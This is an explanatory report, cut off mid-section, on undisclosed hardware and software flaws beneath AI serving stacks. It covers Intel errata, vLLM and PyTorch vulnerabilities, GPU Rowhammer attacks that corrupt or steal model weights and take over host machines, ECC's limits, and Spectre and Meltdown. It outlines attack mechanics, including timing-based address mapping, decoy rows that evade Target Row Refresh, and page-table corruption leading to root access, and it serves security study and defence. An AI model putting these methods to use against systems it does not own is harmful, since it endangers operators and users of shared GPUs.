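# Undisclosed hardware vulnerabilities and the security of AI accelerators and model-serving software

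## What a documented interface covers and what lies beneath it

AI models run on accelerators, chips that companies such as NVIDIA and Google build for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. A chain of software carries each user's request to these chips. Different organisations make the parts of this chain, and each works from a documented interface, the published description of what a component does for the software or user above it, such as an instruction manual or an API reference. Every component also does things that its description leaves out. Much of this undocumented behaviour is harmless, but some of it produces wrong results, and some lets an attacker read or alter data they should not be able to access. An undisclosed vulnerability is a security flaw that nobody has made public, either because nobody knows of it or because the few people who do have kept it secret.

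A notice that Intel published in November 2026 shows how little a reader may learn about a fault. For each processor family, Intel keeps a "specification update" that lists errata, which are notices that a chip departs from its specification. It added an entry titled "Unexpected System Software Behavior on Systems With Intel Hyper-Threading Technology Enabled" to several of these lists. Hyper-Threading lets one physical core run two streams of instructions, or threads, that share the core's execution units and caches. As Sozinov summarises the entry in *Intel finds Hyper-Threading bug affecting multiple Core CPU generations*, slow instructions on one thread, together with certain internal conditions, can delay the other thread, and system software may then misbehave. The fault affects the 12th, 13th and 14th generations of Intel's Core chips and some of the later Core Ultra models. TechPowerUp's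 *Intel Confirms Hyper-Threading Flaw Across Multiple CPU Generations, No Fix Planned* adds two lines of server chips, the Xeon E-2400 and Xeon 6300.

Intel lists the fault as "No Fix", meaning it has no plans to correct it, but says motherboard firmware might mitigate it. Intel does not name the instructions that trigger the delay, or say how often the delay occurs or how long it lasts. According to Hardwareluxx's *Intel dokumentiert Fehler in mehreren Core-Generationen*, Intel also does not say whether the fault can cause crashes, corrupted data or security problems. Switching off Hyper-Threading would remove the precondition for the fault but reduce performance somewhat, and Intel does not recommend it.

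A programmer who reads the entry learns that something can go wrong, but cannot write a test for it or tell afterwards whether it happened. The fault may well be trivial, and most of the affected chips are in desktops and laptops.

### Down the serving stack

Suppose that someone sends a question to a commercial language model. It arrives at the provider's API, which Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, describe as the customer's only window onto what the provider actually served and charged. They put the customer's expectation into a formula. Let M* be the model in the contract and S the function that really answers requests. "Service integrity" then requires, for every request x in the customer's workload,

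D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε,

where D measures how far apart the two distributions of complete outputs are and ε is a small tolerance. The bill must also match the published price. The customer sees some samples from S(x) and a bill, and everything between the API and the silicon is hidden inside S. Engineers call the software part of that, from the accelerator's driver up to the inference server, the serving stack.

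**The inference server** schedules requests and feeds them to the model. vLLM, an open-source server, has a public manual and public code. To save money, a server processes text from several customers in one batch and caches intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. In this arrangement, called multi-tenant sharing, unrelated customers use the same running program and the same accelerator. Each assumes that other customers' requests won't affect its own, but that assumption can fail. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes automated tests of vLLM and another server, SGLang, that found silently corrupted output and interference between requests while the server seemed to run normally.

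The next layer is **the framework**, PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library that vLLM uses to pass messages between processes and machines. vLLM's *Security* page warns that traffic between machines is insecure by default and that operators must put those machines on an isolated network. One vLLM component tried to enforce part of this itself. It took a private network address from the operator, and its developers expected PyTorch to accept connections only at that address. Instead, PyTorch listened on every network interface of the machine and used the address for outgoing connections. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that an attacker who could reach the machine could therefore run code on it. The flaw affected only installations that used this optional component with an older engine, and vLLM 0.8.5 fixed it by forcing PyTorch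 to use the private address. The PyTorch team had received a private report and concluded that its own software was working as intended. The same behaviour was thus deliberate in PyTorch and a critical vulnerability in vLLM, and the source code of both was public.

**The accelerator's libraries and compilers** turn the framework's operations into machine code. On NVIDIA hardware, a programmer writes in CUDA, a dialect of C++. A compiler translates this into PTX, a virtual instruction set that stays usable from one chip generation to the next, and then into SASS, the instructions the chip executes. NVIDIA publishes a specification for PTX but not for SASS (*An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, 2025), so anyone who checks a program at the PTX level has to trust that the last translation is correct. NVIDIA supplies a disassembler, which turns SASS into readable text,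 but no public tool for turning that text back into machine code on recent data-centre chips. In *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with $\mathbb{F}_2$ Linear Algebra*, Gai (2026) built such an assembler by learning the encoding from examples. The method treats each bit of a 128-bit instruction as a sum, modulo 2, of bits that describe the instruction, plus a constant. The encoding was regular enough that the assembler, trained on 3,225 compiled files, exactly reproduced all the executable code it was compared against.

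**The driver** lets the operating system and its programs control the accelerator. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the security of NVIDIA's H100, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) identified which parts of this software are open. NVIDIA has published the source code of the driver modules that run in the operating system's kernel, its privileged core, but the CUDA runtime and the part of the driver that runs inside each application are closed. Programs at this level rely on the page table, which maps a program's own memory addresses to physical memory. Two programs can use the same address and reach different data because their page tables point to different places. A program normally cannot inspect this mapping, so it depends on privileged software to keep the page table correct and on the hardware to follow it.

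**Firmware** is software stored on a device that starts and manages it. It usually has more power over the device than the driver does, and outsiders can seldom read its source code. The H100 has several small processors for this work. One of them, the GPU System Processor, handles initialisation and resource management, and runs a program that NVIDIA distributes only as a signed binary. Another processor checks the signature before the program starts. This proves that the program came from NVIDIA and has not been altered, but not that it is free of mistakes. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's public overviews include these processors in diagrams but give little detail about what they do. NVIDIA assigned attestation (producing a signed statement of what the chip is and what it runs) to one processor in a talk and to another in its patents. The researchers inferred the likely division of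 labour by intercepting messages between the driver and the chip.

The public description of the accelerator itself is equally sparse. NVIDIA documents coarse properties of its caches, such as their capacity, and *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that even a documented capacity may need qualification. The documentation gives 256 KiB for the fast memory in each of the GPU's processing units, which the chip divides between an automatic cache and a "shared" area that the programmer controls. On an H20, a data-centre GPU, the researchers measured a total of 249 KiB under all nine ways of dividing it. When a program requested no shared memory, the chip still set aside 32 KiB for it, leaving 217 KiB of cache.

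The seven-kibibyte gap shows that outsiders learn about such a chip by timing it, though the gap itself is not a security hole. *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025) applied the same general method to the processing units of an older NVIDIA generation, running a few instructions at a time and counting clock cycles to test guesses about the design. Wang and colleagues then built their findings into a GPU simulator, whose average error across four GPUs fell from 31.69% to 22.24%, so even the best reconstruction is still off by more than a fifth on average.

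**Memory chips** come from specialised makers, which build them to published industry standards. Every layer described so far depends on a stored bit keeping its value until software changes it. Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory break this assumption by repeatedly activating rows of memory to flip bits in physically neighbouring rows. Encryption at higher layers doesn't solve every problem at this level because, as Gu and colleagues note, code and data must be unencrypted in the H100's memory while the chip works on them.

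**The host processor** is the ordinary CPU, usually from Intel or AMD, that runs the operating system, the driver and the inference server. Its makers publish thousands of pages of manuals. Devices such as GPUs can read and write main memory without going through the CPU, so the host also needs an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory each device may reach. The operating system sets these limits and assumes that the IOMMU enforces them. In two of the errata in Intel's specification update for the Core Series 3 processors (Intel, 2026), the company's IOMMU, called VT-d, does not check that certain reserved fields contain zero. Intel states that it knows of no functional consequence for one of them. Of the 37 errata in the update, 36 are marked "No Fix".

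### What a specification promises

A processor's manual describes its instruction set, meaning the instructions a program may use and the effect of each on the registers and memory that software can see. The microarchitecture is the internal design that carries out those instructions, including the caches, the circuits that predict which instruction will come next, and the schedulers that decide what runs when. The manual leaves most of this design open so that the maker can change it every generation without breaking old programs. NVIDIA goes further than Intel by keeping PTX stable while changing the real instruction set underneath it.

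A chip can violate its specification. Intel's erratum ADL064, "CPU May Not Load The Most Recent Data", is a clear example, because a program that reads a memory location expects the latest value there. A chip can also be insecure while meeting its specification. In the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, processors computed the results described in their manuals, but attackers could infer secrets from how long memory accesses took. Engineers can in principle catch a violation by testing the chip against its manual, but such testing can't find a timing leak if the manual doesn't specify timing.

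Intel lists departures from specification in its specification updates and security issues in its *Platform Security Guidance*. The latter is a table that shows which known vulnerabilities affect each processor and, where one exists, which update to its microcode (the chip's low-level, replaceable control code) applies. The Hyper-Threading fault does not fit clearly into either category, because two threads on one core always compete for its resources and programmers have no general guarantee of a fixed speed. Yet Intel classed this delay as an erratum, presumably because it can disturb an operating system that relies on work finishing by a deadline. Hardwareluxx suggests missed time limits as one possible effect, but Intel has not confirmed this.

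The specification also keeps changing after the chip goes on sale. Intel (2025), the update for the 12th-generation Core chips, shows that the numbered list of errata ran to 24 in its first version in October 2021 and to 82 by August 2025, with three entries withdrawn. The Hyper-Threading fault is number 95 in the same series, so Intel documented it about five years after the chips' launch. Intel tells designers to assume that every erratum documented for a given revision of a chip is present in every copy of that revision. A careful engineer therefore treats the growing list of faults as part of the interface.

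Three things that people easily run together need separate names:

- *Undocumented behaviour* is whatever a component does that its published description leaves out. The 32 KiB that the H20 reserves is an example, and nothing suggests that it harms anyone.
- An *error* is something the maker did not intend. Hannaford, in *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, gives Intel's account of one: a clock circuit in these chips ages badly under high voltage and temperature, and the processor becomes unstable.
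- A *deliberate hidden function* is something the maker built on purpose and kept out of the public description, for instance a means of testing chips in the factory.

Undocumented hardware features included on purpose and those left in by mistake can look the same from outside. In 2023 the security firm Kaspersky described Operation Triangulation, a spyware campaign against iPhones that used hardware registers in Apple's chips which no public document mentioned. Kaspersky guessed that Apple or its factory had wanted the registers for debugging or testing, or that they were there by mistake. The practical danger was the same in both cases. An investigator can rarely establish intent from the chip's behaviour alone and needs evidence from inside the company.

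### Who knows about a flaw

How dangerous a flaw is at a given moment depends partly on who knows of it.

What lies beneath the interface may be **unknown to everyone**. Examples can come only from hindsight, and Intel's ageing clock circuit is a fair one. Owners of the chips saw crashes before anyone could explain them, and Intel found the circuit only after a long investigation.

A fault may be **known only to its maker**. This must have been true of the Hyper-Threading fault for some time before November 2026, since Intel had to study it before describing it. Intel still has not published whatever it knows about the instructions that trigger the fault. Its public specification updates mention another edition for customers who have signed a nondisclosure agreement, so "the maker" can include business partners.

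An undisclosed vulnerability may be shared under embargo, an agreed period of secrecy in which companies prepare fixes. Researchers reported Spectre to chip makers in June 2017, and the public learned of it in January 2018.

It may be **known to an attacker only**, as with the iPhone registers. Apple presumably knew that its own chips contained them, but there is no sign that anyone outside the campaign knew they could defeat the phone's memory protection until Kaspersky analysed the attack. Apple then fixed the flaw in 2023. This is the worst state for a defender, who has no notice to read and no update to install. It is also hard to tell from the first state, because to everyone but the attacker there appears to be no flaw.

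A vulnerability may be **public but unpatched**, sometimes by choice. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* describes a flaw in vLLM's old V0 engine that let an attacker run code on a server when an operator had spread one model over several machines. The maintainers decided not to fix it because they judged that the repair would be invasive and the set-up rare, and the old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They advised anyone still using the engine to keep the machines on a secure network. That seems reasonable, provided the people who run the old engine read the notice.

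Finally, a flaw may be **public and patched**. In November 2022 Intel added erratum ADL048 to its list for 12th-generation processors. Certain control bits that system software sets to restrict branch prediction might not work correctly. Those bits exist to block Spectre-family attacks, so an operating system could have switched on a defence as the manual describes without getting the protection. Intel now lists the erratum as "Fixed" on every affected line, which by its definition means corrected in hardware, firmware or software. If the correction is an update, a machine still has the fault until its owner installs it.

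## Bit flips in accelerator memory

A Rowhammer attack needs no special privileges because the attacker's program only reads its own memory. Reading it repeatedly can flip nearby bits, which may belong to another program or to the driver. Researchers have known of this effect in the main memory of PCs and servers for over a decade. In 2025 a team at the University of Toronto produced it in the separate memory of a graphics card, where five days of hammering flipped eight bits. By August 2026 the same group could produce tens of thousands of flips, enough to defeat the error correction that NVIDIA had recommended as the remedy.

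### How reading one row disturbs the next

A DRAM chip, the usual kind of working memory, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and the rows are grouped into banks. On NVIDIA's RTX A6000, the workstation card used in most of these experiments, a row holds 2 KB and a bank has about 65,000 rows. To read any data, the chip must first activate the whole row that contains it, which copies the row into a buffer shared by all the rows in the bank. The buffer holds one row at a time, so a program that alternates between two rows in a bank forces an activation with every read.

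Charge leaks out of the cells, so the card has to refresh them. The standard for GDDR6, the graphics memory on these cards, calls for a refresh command at least every 1.9 microseconds. Each command recharges some of the rows, and a full round covers every row within 32 milliseconds. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) measured a command every 1.4 microseconds and a full round in 23 milliseconds on the A6000.

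Each activation also makes the physically adjacent rows leak charge a little faster. If an attacker activates a row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in an adjacent row loses so much charge that the chip misreads it. The weakest cell the team found on the A6000 flipped after about 12,300 activations. Earlier studies found thresholds of 139,000 for DDR3 memory and about 10,000 for the newer DDR4. A bank can activate a row roughly every 45 nanoseconds, or about 500,000 times in 23 milliseconds, which is about forty times the number needed to flip that cell.

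Memory makers responded with Target Row Refresh, a circuit inside the memory chip that detects rows with many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. They do not publish how it selects rows. The circuit has little storage, and the Toronto team inferred that on the A6000 it can track only 16 rows per bank. An attacker can therefore activate decoy rows to keep the hammered row from being tracked. There is time for this because the attacker can make forty times as many activations between regular refreshes as are needed to flip a bit.

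### Eight flips and a ruined model

A Rowhammer attacker needs to know which memory rows are physically adjacent, but a program uses only virtual addresses. On a CPU, an administrator can look up the physical address behind a virtual one. On its GPUs, NVIDIA hides physical addresses even from administrators, and it does not publish the function that maps addresses to banks and rows.

Lin and colleagues worked without the function, sorting the card's addresses into banks and rows by timing pairs of reads. Two reads take longer when they fall in different rows of one bank, because the bank has to close one row before it opens the other. The sorting took about four hours per bank, but the resulting table still worked after a restart, since the driver lays out very large allocations the same way each time. They also used timing to find the refresh interval. Memory access takes about four times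 as long on a GPU as on a CPU, and the attack made up for this as GPUs normally do, by running many threads at once.

Hammering four memory banks on a 48 GB card, about half a gigabyte in total, flipped at least one bit in each bank. An A100 data-centre card and a laptop RTX 3080 showed no flips.

What eight flips can do depends on where they land. Many neural networks store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, with one sign bit s, five exponent bits e and ten fraction bits f. For ordinary values the number is

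(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024).

A weight of 0.03125, or 2^−5, has an exponent field of 10, which is 01010 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, the field becomes 11010, or 26, and the weight becomes 2^11, or 2,048. The flip adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. The top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes most weights in a typical network, so most weights can undergo this flip. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of the same weight would change it only to about 0.03128.

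The team tried this on five image-recognition models. Attacker and victim took turns on one card and shared a common memory manager that reassigns freed memory immediately. The attacker freed the block containing a known weak bit, waited for the victim's program to load weights into it, and then hammered. The researchers made 50 attempts on each model, with the weights in a different position each time, and reported the worst result. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.08% with one flip and 0.02% with another, no better than random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Eight attempts were enough, on average, to destroy over 99% of the models' accuracy. Two other flips landed in fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For models with 32-bit weights, none of the eight flips lined up with the top exponent bit.

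This is crude sabotage, and an owner whose model suddenly gets everything wrong will notice. The attack also needed a card with its error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. NVIDIA noted this requirement in its first notice on the subject, dated 9 July 2025 and quoted in IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (2025), and advised customers to turn ECC on. ECC stores extra bits alongside the data so that the card can repair any single flipped bit, and the team had produced only single flips.

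### From a wrong weight to the whole machine

A GPU's page tables are a better target for an attacker than the model weights stored on it. NVIDIA keeps the page tables in the GPU's own memory, in the same chips as users' data. Each entry holds the number of a physical page, and a bit flip in that number can make a program's address point to a page the program should not be able to access. If that page contains another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can rewrite its entries and then read and change everything in the GPU's memory.

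Three teams presented attacks of this kind at the same security symposium in May 2026. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) needed to find out where NVIDIA's driver puts its page tables, because an attacker couldn't hammer a row beside them if the driver kept them well away from users' data. The researchers added a few lines of logging to the open-source part of the driver. They found that it starts with a region far from user data, but once that region is full, it takes more regions from the same pool as user data. An attacker can therefore bring page tables within reach by making the driver create enough of them.

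In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues criticised GPUHammer for testing a single card and set out to learn how common the weakness is. According to Tom's Hardware, they tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory and found most of them vulnerable. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues targeted the directory one level above the GPU's page tables, which records where those tables are. They counted 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000.

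An attacker who controls the GPU can reach the host computer because each page-table entry records whether its page is in GPU memory or the host's main memory. An attacker who can write entries can point one at main memory and use the GPU to read and write there. The IOMMU is meant to prevent this. GDDRHammer and GeForge took over the host only with the IOMMU off, which is the default in BIOS settings according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

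GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU enabled. The driver has to leave some areas of main memory open to the GPU so that the two can exchange data, and NVIDIA's driver trusted the data in these areas. By writing false values there, the researchers made the driver write out of bounds in kernel memory. This led to a root shell, which gave them full administrator control. Saileshwar told The Hacker News (2026) that this step exploits memory-safety bugs in the driver. The IOMMU enforced its limits correctly, but the driver's design wrongly assumed that only trustworthy parts of the GPU could write within them. Unlike a leaky memory cell, such a bug can be fixed with a software update.

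Lin and colleagues also demonstrated attacks that stay within the GPU. They read secret keys from NVIDIA's library for quantum-resistant cryptography while it was running, and copied a language model's weights. They also changed one branch instruction in the machine code of cuBLAS, the library that does the matrix arithmetic for most models on NVIDIA hardware, and accuracy dropped from as much as 80% to zero. This change left the weights intact, so checking them would not have revealed it.

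All of this assumed that ECC was off, which was realistic. GPUBreach found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The attacks of spring 2026 still posed no danger to owners who had followed NVIDIA's advice to enable ECC.

### Why there had been so few flips

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier attacks on GPU memory had been weak, so their low flip counts are poor evidence that graphics memory is tougher than ordinary memory. The best of those attacks, GDDRHammer, produced 758 flips per gigabyte, compared with up to 550,000 for the best published attack on ordinary DDR4 memory.

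Part of the problem was that a GPU saves bandwidth by merging memory requests that go to the same place. NVIDIA's programming guide describes this for the cache nearest the processor but gives little detail about the rest of the memory system. The researchers timed short bursts of reads and concluded that the memory controller also merges certain repeated reads of a row, so a program that reads a row three times may activate it only once. As a result, earlier teams could not concentrate their activations on the rows that mattered, and some may not have known it. Wan and colleagues had described GeForge's hammering as uneven, with more activations on the important rows, but the Toronto team thinks merging made the activations even again.

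Target Row Refresh probably acts only once in about 72 refresh commands, or roughly every tenth of a millisecond, rather than at every command as previously assumed. The researchers inferred this by checking which rhythms of access reproduced a known bit flip. Between these actions, only the ordinary refresh protects the neighbours of a heavily accessed row.

Using both facts, the researchers reached up to 110,000 activations of the important rows in one refresh period, 6.6 times the earlier rate and almost nine times what the weakest cell can withstand. They hammered four banks on each of four NVIDIA Ampere cards, with ECC off, and repeated the GPUHammer attack on the same cards for comparison.

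| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 |

The paper's headline claim of 500 to 23,500 times more flips than earlier attacks slightly overstates the improvement, because it compares the new result on the A5000, the most vulnerable card, with older results on the A6000. On identical cards, the gain over GPUHammer was still large, at between 143 and 2,602 times. On the A6000 with ECC off, the time needed to find a usable flip and take over the host fell from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

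### What ECC does with one, two and three flips

NVIDIA says its ECC can correct one flipped bit and detect two. An extended Hamming code, a small code of the same family, illustrates how this works and what its limits are.

Suppose the four data bits 1011 occupy positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word, numbered from the left. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, chosen so that the position numbers of all the 1s XOR to 0 (XOR, written ⊕, is binary addition without carrying). The result is 0110011, which has 1s at positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and 2 ⊕ 3 ⊕ 6 ⊕ 7 = 0. An eighth bit makes the total number of 1s even. Here it is 0, because the word already has four 1s.

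When the memory controller reads the word back, it recomputes the XOR and counts the 1s. If the XOR is zero and the count is even, it passes the data on. An odd count means that a single bit has flipped, and the XOR gives the position of that bit.

| Flipped positions | XOR | Number of 1s | What the decoder does | Data returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | even | nothing | 1011 |
| 5 | 5 | odd | flips position 5 back | 1011 |
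| 5 and 6 | 5 ⊕ 6 = 3 | even | reports an error it cannot correct | unusable |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 4 ⊕ 5 ⊕ 6 = 7 | odd | flips position 7 | 1100 |

With two flips, the decoder detects an error but cannot locate it, because flips at positions 1 and 2, or at 4 and 7, would also give a syndrome of 3. Three flips give the same result as a single flip at position 7, so the decoder flips that bit, which was correct. It then logs a successful correction, although four bits are now wrong.

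NVIDIA does not publish the error-correcting code its cards use. Lin and colleagues inferred from the GPUThor experiments that each 16 bytes of data have one byte of check bits. This description must be incomplete, because a code that corrects any single flip and detects any pair of flips needs nine check bits for 128 bits of data, and a byte has only eight. But the behaviour they saw matched the small example, including the fourth wrong bit.

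How well ECC works depends on how often two or three flips fall within the same 16 bytes. Across the four cards, the researchers counted 387 such pairs and 2 triples, with 306 of the pairs and both triples on the A5000. They counted these with ECC off, so the figures estimate what ECC would have to handle. Some press reports, including The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), instead present them as errors that occurred with ECC on.

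The flips produced about as many pairs as chance predicts. If N flips fall at random among W blocks, the expected number of pairs that share a block is about N²/(2W). The four banks on the A5000 contain 16.8 million blocks of 16 bytes, so the formula gives 266 pairs, compared with 306 observed. For the A6000 it gives 49, compared with 53 observed. The expected number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips. At GPUHammer's 22 flips on the A6000, the chance of even one pair was below one in 100,000, and ECC looked like a complete defense.

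The researchers could enable ECC only on the A6000 in their own laboratory, because the cloud provider for the other cards did not allow it. Across four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple bit flip that ECC silently turned into wrong data.

On these cards, even a detected error stops every program on the GPU and forces a reset. An attacker who causes about one such error an hour could keep a card in a cloud machine out of service for 5.5 hours a day, because the machine takes some 20 minutes to restore. Each error also uses up one of the eight spare rows in its memory bank. At the ninth error in a bank, the card flags itself as defective and qualifies for replacement under warranty. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours.

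But the driver takes up to 10 milliseconds to shut the GPU down after the hardware detects the error, and running programs can still use the corrupted data during that time. If the error is in a page table, the GPU uses the corrupted entry. The researchers altered main memory and gained administrator access to the host in less than one millisecond, and that change persisted after the crash. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in locations that could be used for this attack. Preparation took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

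This attack again required the IOMMU to be off, because 10 milliseconds is too short for GPUBreach's indirect route through the driver. The silent triple flip had no such time limit, and the researchers used it to take over the host with ECC and the IOMMU both on. They had only one such flip, on one card, which is too little evidence to estimate how often an attacker would find another.

### What secrecy bought

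Each attack depended on details that the manufacturers had not published: how addresses map to rows, where page tables go, which requests the memory controller merges, when Target Row Refresh acts, and how the ECC scheme works. To study the ECC scheme, Lin and colleagues used a counter of corrected errors that any user of the card can read. They also found that a program takes 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 when the hardware corrects an error during its run.

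Secrecy probably slowed Rowhammer research on graphics cards. The first results on a separate graphics card came more than ten years after the first on CPUs, and researchers had no open test equipment for GDDR6 as they had for ordinary memory. However, an attacker has to work out each undisclosed detail only once, because it is the same on every card of that model.

Meanwhile, the delay misled the people it was supposed to protect. Flip counts in 2025 and early 2026 were low largely because outsiders did not yet know enough about merging and refresh timing, but the low counts looked like a property of the memory. The case for ECC as a sufficient defence rested on those counts. To check it, an owner would have needed the same unpublished facts as an attacker. NVIDIA and its memory suppliers were better placed to check, though nothing public shows whether they did.

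### Which cards are affected

GPUThor caused bit flips on only four GPU models, and the flip counts for those models come from very few cards. It caused none on the other cards the team rented, which were the L4, L40 and workstation models of the newer Ada generation (GDDR6), the RTX 4090 (GDDR6X) and the A30 (HBM2, a type of stacked memory). An A10 and a laptop RTX 3080 also had no flips, although both are Ampere cards with GDDR6, so a card's generation and memory type are not enough to tell whether it is vulnerable.

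The negative results are weaker evidence than the positive ones. The team hammered one gigabyte on each of these cards, using patterns developed for a different version of Target Row Refresh. Newer memory types such as HBM3 and GDDR7 also have error correction inside the memory chip, which can hide single flips from an experimenter while leaving double and triple flips possible. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, this correction is always active on the Hopper and Blackwell cards that support it. From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's server cards can confine a detected error to the affected program, which weakens the denial-of-service attack. However, they still use the same class of error-correcting code, which a triple flip would pass through.

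No one has publicly shown a Rowhammer bit flip on the HBM-based cards that do most of the world's large-scale AI training and serving. The attacker must also be able to run their own code on the GPU, which a customer who only sends text to a chatbot cannot do. As far as is publicly known, no one has used Rowhammer in an attack outside research, on any kind of memory.

### NVIDIA's current advice and the stronger defences

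NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, a few days before the GPUThor paper appeared. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing capacity for researchers, summarised the notice for its members. NVIDIA still recommends enabling ECC, but now together with the IOMMU, and no longer treats ECC alone as a complete defence. It also advises owners to monitor memory errors, unexpected resets and the replacement of faulty memory rows, to reconsider which users share a GPU, and to use data-centre products in higher-risk settings. A driver update cannot fully solve the problem. The notice has no CVE, the public identifier normally given to disclosed vulnerabilities, because Rowhammer is a general weakness of DRAM.

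According to NVIDIA, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. That fits the attack through detected errors, but it fits the silent triple flip less well, because the researchers bypassed the IOMMU through the driver in that attack. Monitoring has gaps too. A burst of corrected errors is a good sign of hammering, but the GPUThor team found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and silent corruption never triggers the replacement of a row.

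Many cards run without ECC because it slows programs and reduces usable memory. In the GPUHammer study, Lin and colleagues found that ECC on the A6000 slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. The check bits also take up about 6% of the memory, or 3 of the card's 48 GB. Someone who rents out GPUs by the hour loses significant income this way, but ECC still seems worthwhile on a card that strangers share.

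Some other defenses need only software changes. The driver could place large allocations differently on each run, so an attacker would have to map the memory again each time. Memory managers could wait before reusing freed blocks, which would make it harder to place a victim's data on a weak bit. Keeping page tables physically separate from users' data, as researchers have long proposed for CPUs, would remove the easiest target. All of these measures would make attacks harder, but none would repair the weak cells.

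Stopping the flips requires new hardware. Per-Row Activation Counting, already part of the DDR5 standard for main memory, gives every row its own counter, so decoys can no longer displace other rows from tracking. Refresh Management gives the memory chip extra time for protective refreshes when a bank has been busy. Some chips with GDDR6X appear to use it already, which may be one reason GPUThor failed on that memory. Stronger codes such as Chipkill, which servers use to keep running when an entire memory chip fails, would correct many of the multiple flips that defeat the present ECC, but they would need more storage and bandwidth. Lin and colleagues point out that nobody has yet measured the overhead that most hardware defences designed for CPU memory would add on a GPU.

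## Data leaks between programs that share a processor

Some attacks only read what another program has left behind in hardware it shares with the attacker's program. Unlike Rowhammer, they do not change data, so they cause no damage that an owner might notice. Sometimes the other program's data is still there, but more often the attacker has to reconstruct it through a side channel, which is a leak of information through timing, power use or another unintended effect.

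### Spectre and Meltdown

A processor may wait several hundred clock cycles for a value from main memory. To avoid idling, it predicts which path the program will take and continues along it, a technique called speculative execution. It keeps the results if the prediction was right; otherwise it discards them and restores its registers. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that this clean-up is incomplete.

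Suppose a program holds a list of ten public numbers and looks up number x for anyone who asks, after checking that x is no larger than 10. An attacker asks for number 5,000. The place in the program's memory where that number would be holds one byte of a password, with the value 84.

1. The program compares 5,000 with the length of the list. The length is not in the processor's cache, so it has to come from main memory.
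2. Earlier requests all passed the check. The processor predicts that this one will pass too, and reads the secret byte.
3. The program's next step uses the number it has read to pick an entry from a second table. The processor loads entry 84 of that table into the cache.
4. The length arrives. The processor detects its mistake, discards the 84 and continues as if it had refused the request at once.

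Entry 84 is still in the cache, so reading it is faster than reading the others. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the attacker times a read of each of the 256 entries it could have selected, and the fast read reveals the byte's value. Kocher, Horn and colleagues reported in a shorter version of *Spectre Attacks* that an unoptimised demonstration read about 10 KB a second this way, with an error rate below 0.01%. A script on a web page could also read private data from the browser process it ran in.

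Meltdown is a related attack in which the attacker's program tries to read the operating system kernel's memory. The page table forbids this, and the processor raises an error. But Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) found in *Meltdown* that on many Intel chips, the instructions after the forbidden read could by then have already run, using the secret value and leaving the same kind of trace in the cache. To save time, operating systems kept the kernel in every program's page tables, and the kernel's part usually covered most or all of physical memory. An unprivileged program could therefore read nearly all of the machine's memory, at up to 503 KB a second.

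*A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains that software could fix Meltdown: the operating system removes the kernel from each program's page tables, so a malicious program has no address for kernel memory. Researchers had designed this separation earlier to stop programs from finding out where the kernel sits in memory. It does not help against Spectre, in which the victim program reads only memory it is allowed to read, but at a time when it should not.

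Both attacks leave registers and memory in the state the instruction manual requires, but they also leave a trace in the cache, which the manual does not describe. Kocher and colleagues traced Spectre to a combination of widely used design features rather than a mistake in any single component. They found it in every speculating processor they tested, across Intel, AMD and Arm designs.

The gap in the manual also made repairs harder. Programmers needed an instruction that would stop speculation at a chosen point. Intel's LFENCE seemed to do so in tests, but Intel's definition of the instruction did not guarantee it. After reading a draft of the paper, Intel's engineers told Kocher and colleagues that Intel would revise the definition, which meant programmers could rely on the behaviour. Kocher and colleagues wanted much more. They wrote that nobody could tell whether a given piece of code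 was safe across current processors, and that instruction set definitions should specify what a chip may leak. Researchers now write such specifications formally, as leakage contracts.

### New flaws of the same kind

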